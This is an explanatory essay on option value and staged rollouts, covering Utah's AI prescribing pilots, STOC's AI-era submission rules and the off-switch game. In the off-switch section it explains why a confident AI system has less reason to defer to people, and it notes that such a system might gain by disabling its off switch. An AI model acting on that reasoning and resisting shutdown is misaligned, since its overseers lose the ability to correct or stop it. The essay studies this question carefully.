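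Real trials sometimes mislead. Members might be charmed by the novelty, or come to approve only because they have got used to the agents. Suppose the trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever outcome is the true one. The members then close the shop floor rightly in 48% of cases and wrongly in 8%:

0.9 × (0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 12) − 0.5 ≈ 2.96

That is still more than twice the value of deciding now. With these numbers, a trial is better than closing at once if it is right more than about 62% of the time.

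The members could also permanently close half the aisles. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that some conclusions about option value need modifying when people can take a partial step. Such a step commits them to something, but they may also learn from it.

### When the advantage disappears

| What is different about the trial | Value of trying first |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it reveals the truth and members can reverse it | 4.90 |
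| Half of the bad outcomes appear only after it ends | 2.74 |
| A rival shop moves first and leaves only 3 of the 10 to gain | 1.12 |
| Waiting destroys three-quarters of the benefit | 1.00 |
| All of the bad outcomes appear only after it ends | 0.58 |
| Members can't reverse it | 0.58 |

(Closing the shop floor at once is worth 1.2.)

The last two rows have the same value because in both cases the members end up closing the shop floor whatever happens, with the added burden of a trial and a delay. Late harms are more dangerous in practice because the members would believe they had tested the idea.

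A trial can also be harder to reverse than it looks. For example, the shelves may still be in storage, but the butcher may have found another job. So Collingridge's dilemma, that people can easily change a technology only before they know its effects, can begin during the trial.

Some institutions can't wait, even if they want to. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) discusses how universities should hire theoretical computer scientists now that AI can prove theorems and write papers. A company might put off hiring until it knows what role AI will play in research, but university departments tend to fill a post when they have one because they may not have it next year.

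Delay can also do permanent damage. If a regulator postpones an AI that prescribes acne treatment, some patients with severe acne may develop scars while they wait months for a dermatologist.

### Permission in stages

Utah has tried to get some of the benefits early while limiting the harm. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and prices start at $4.99 a month. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's stages.

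| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not stated |

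To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

This is an example of option value, because the state risks harm to only a few patients at a time and can stop before the number grows. However, small groups can reveal only common problems. If one patient in 34 had a serious reaction, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. Even if 500 patients had no serious reaction, the true rate could still be one in 170. That level of assurance may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be weak for heart medicines.

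People can disagree about whether the stages are cautious enough, as they did over an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets. The board members had a point about timing, though, because officials had consulted other medical specialists before the launch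 and promised the board a larger part in vetting future pilots only after the board objected.

### Safety, and what patients want

The conditions for moving between Nolla's stages are about safety and accuracy. Physicians are a sensible standard here because they have treated acne for decades. But the result depends on how officials count disagreements. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of Doctronic's renewal decisions, or 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases. Only the second figure would meet the acne pilot's standard.

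Agreement with physicians doesn't show whether patients want an AI to prescribe for them. Besides safety, the renewal pilot is meant to measure outcomes such as patient access and satisfaction, according to Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*, but officials postponed most of these measurements. After about three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes such as praise for round-the-clock availability and support for several languages, according to a status report, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

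Checking safety first makes sense, since a satisfied patient may not know that a prescription is wrong. But officials could easily ask about preferences from the first day, and they can't find out later what patients wanted before using the AI.

Satisfaction scores would also be hard to interpret. Someone who picks a $4.99 app over a long wait for a dermatologist has shown that they want cheap, quick treatment. They might still prefer a human if both cost the same and were available the same day. Utah could offer a random group of patients that choice, once before their first prescription and again six months later. Nolla's patients can already message a physician at no extra cost, so the state could at least record how many do and whether they want medical advice or a person to talk to.

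### Conference rules as experiments

Researchers in theoretical computer science have had to write rules about AI while still working out what they want from published papers. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For the 2027 conference, its organisers expected AI to produce many more, some by authors who couldn't explain their own results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the response, which the 99-member programme committee adopted by a vote:

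- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names and are public.
- An author must record a video explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, and should disclose how.

The organisers call these rules experiments and plan to use what they learn to improve later conferences. In the STOC call for papers, they told authors to post their work on a public preprint server, but before the deadline they decided to post the submissions themselves. Authors can also ask for an exception to any rule.

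The limit of five did not keep submissions down to the level of earlier years. The organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit, so we can't tell from the total whether the limit helped.

The rules as a whole have the same weakness, since every author faced all of them at once. If the talks in June 2027 are unusually clear, the videos may have discouraged authors who didn't understand their papers, or the committee may just have chosen better speakers. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML instead used two sets of rules, one that banned AI in reviewing and one that allowed some uses (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the organisers used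 randomisation partly to compare the results and inform later rules.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the authors' videos but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee could similarly hide the videos for a random half of the papers until reviewers had given a first opinion, then see how often a video changed the decision.

Such a comparison would show what a rule does, but researchers would still have to decide whether they like the result. STOC's organisers want the conference both to select the best papers and to bring together people who can learn from each other. These aims can now conflict, because the best proof may come from someone who can't explain it. FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, is asking its community which of the conference's traditional goals should remain a priority. *FOCS community survey*,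 by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, stresses that the answers won't bind anyone.

### How far an AI system should defer

Conference committees can meet again next year, but an AI agent may have to decide many times a day whether to follow its own estimate or its user's instructions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a simple version of this problem. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but the robot is unsure what U is. It has three options:

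1. It can act at once, and the person gets U.
2. It can switch itself off, and the person gets 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

If the person always knows whether U is positive, their answer is as informative as a perfect trial and takes no time. Waiting for that answer is then never worse than the other options, because the action goes ahead only when it is good. With the supermarket's numbers, acting at once is worth 1.2 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6.

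Now suppose the person is right with probability q. Waiting is then worth 6q − 4.8(1 − q), which is more than 1.2 if q is above about 56%. A system this unsure should consult even a fairly poor judge, but the more confident the system is, the more accurate the judge has to be.

| System's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | How often the person must be right for waiting to be better |
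|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 56% |
| 80% | 5.6 | 77% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 94% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. When the system's uncertainty follows a bell curve, they show that the advantage of waiting is:

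σ² × s − |μ| × P(override)

Here μ is the system's average estimate of U, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. P(override) is the chance that the person goes against what the system would have done. The second term is therefore what would be lost if the overrides were random. When the person is a beginner, the important quantity is *s*, which measures how much more willing they become to allow an action as its true value rises. Someone who guesses has an *s* of zero, and a system gains nothing by waiting for them. A customer who has mixed up a shopping agent's two settings has a negative *s*, because they tend to stop the purchases they would want and allow the others.

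*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion, that a system too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let that person switch it off. This looks like a strong argument against deferring to people who are new to a technology.

In a new domain, however, the system's confidence comes largely from other beginners or from the same person's earlier choices. The observer who became 99.75% sure that a customer valued convenience, for example, had assumed that the customer understood the settings. At that confidence, the customer would have to be right 99.7% of the time for the agent to gain by waiting. If the observer allows a 10% chance that the customer has swapped the settings, the confidence falls to 89.8% and the required accuracy to 88%. A system that properly accounts for its teachers' inexperience will therefore defer more.

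This doesn't make the customer more accurate. A customer who confused the settings last week will probably confuse them again when the agent asks for permission, so the same mistake can corrupt both the agent's estimate and the customer's correction of it. The agent would do better to explain in plain words what it is about to do ("I will pay $212 now, without asking again") and wait for an answer. The explanation raises *s*, which neither acting nor silently waiting would do.

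Making a system more uncertain than the evidence justifies doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the system less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. Their model also assumes that the system can learn what the person prefers only from the person's answer. If it could learn this another way, it might gain by disabling the off switch, finding out more and then deciding for itself.

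### Deferring to people who may be wrong

In the off-switch game, people keep control only as long as they are good enough judges. Some reasons to defer to them don't depend on how well they judge.

One reason to accept people's choices while their preferences are still forming is that the decision belongs to them. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. A shopping agent could follow the same rule by correcting a customer who has mixed up two settings and then accepting the customer's choice, even if its model predicts regret. Mill excluded children, so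 his argument wouldn't give a toddler an off switch. It also covers only people's own affairs, so it doesn't entitle someone wearing AI glasses to decide what the glasses record of their friends.

The other reason is safety. If a system's estimate of what people want is badly wrong, its estimate of when to listen to them may be wrong too. An off switch that works only when the system expects the person to be right would then fail when people most needed it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a system accept shutdown by adjusting its goals so that it was indifferent to being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that an indifferent system has no reason to keep its off switch working. Their own system has one, but loses it when it becomes confident enough about what people want.

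The safety argument supports obeying "stop" more readily than "go ahead". Stopping a grocery order usually does little harm, since the customer can reorder, but the agent may be unable to recover money it has spent. A car on a motorway can still obey "stop", though it needs to find a safe place first.

Deferring to people works less well when they are still learning what they prefer. In the assistive bandit, a machine that always followed people's most frequent request could leave them stuck with the result of one unlucky first try. To avoid this, an agent could accept a customer's refusal and offer the option again some months later, perhaps for a single order. Customers who find these repeat offers annoying should be able to turn them off.

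### Who explores and who bears the risk

Everyone benefits from what the first users find out, so everyone has a reason to let someone else go first. If a neighbouring town ran the supermarket trial and the members could learn as much from watching it, they would avoid the 0.5 they lose by running their own trial, and waiting would be worth 5.4 instead of 4.9. If every town reasoned this way, nobody would run the trial. A discount for early users can encourage people to go first, but it attracts people who are short of money. Acne patients who can't afford a dermatologist have more reason than others to try a $4.99 app.

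The incentive to run a trial depends on who bears the losses from a mistake. Suppose a company owned the supermarket and received the +10, while its customers suffered the −12. Closing the shop floor at once would then be worth 6 to the company, and a trial only 4.9 if a bad result obliged it to keep the shop open. If the company had to compensate its customers in full, it would face the members' original figures, 1.2 for closing at once and 4.9 for a trial, and would choose the trial.

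Utah's contract with Nolla goes partway in this direction. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's output, and patients who suffer physical harm keep most of their usual legal remedies. But nobody knows how well these remedies will work. Health law professor Michelle Mello explains in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether the company behind a prescribing AI is responsible as a doctor would be.

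The stages also expose patients to different risks. Nolla's first 100 patients try the least tested version, but two physicians check every prescription. In the third stage, a wrong prescription that causes no reported side effect has a 90% chance of never being checked by a physician. Later patients therefore depend heavily on how well the earlier stages worked, and on the AI and its patients staying much the same.

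Rules that limit exploration can restrict newcomers the most. ICLR, another machine learning conference, allows 20 submissions per author in 2027 but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. Newcomers may well submit more weak papers, but they also have the least say in the rules. According to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), STOC's limit of five might hurt students whose advisor is on many papers, and the videos might count against authors who aren't native English speakers. The committee could check this by comparing acceptance rates with earlier years, though the papers have also changed.

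### Rules that expire and rules that reopen

Because people tend to defend whatever is already in place, it matters whether a rule has an end date, when it lapses unless someone renews it, or only a review date, after which it continues by default. Nolla's permission lasts 12 months from launch, so the state has to decide again if it wants the pilot to continue. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the director of the state's AI office describes such permissions as temporary, tailored to one company, and lasting one to three years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office then recommends changes to the law based on what it has learned.

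An end date helps only if enough evidence has been collected by then. Nolla could reach its third stage after 12 weeks, which would leave 40 weeks to observe what happens with light supervision. But the Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase after three months, with most measures of benefit scheduled for later. If Nolla's pilot went as slowly, officials might have to decide whether to renew it knowing a lot about safety but almost nothing about whether patients preferred it. They could avoid this by deciding in advance what to measure by which month and what to do if the results are unclear.

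Expiry can also hurt people who have come to rely on a permission. A patient shouldn't lose a treatment that works because the AI's permission to provide it has expired. A sensible agreement would stop the AI from taking new patients from the expiry date and give existing ones time to find a doctor.

Restrictions can go out of date as quickly as permissions. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned authors from using AI to generate text for its 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ban with a requirement to disclose such use, and human authors remain responsible for the work. Authors who obeyed the ban may have lost some time, but the conference could lift it without undoing anything.

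A later committee can revise a rule more easily if it knows what the rule was for. STOC's organisers listed the problems they wanted to solve, including too many submissions to discuss properly and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. If reviewers with AI tools can soon handle 3,000 submissions, the first problem will no longer justify the limit of five. The case for the videos may last longer, because it depends on whether researchers still want to hear from someone who understands the proof.
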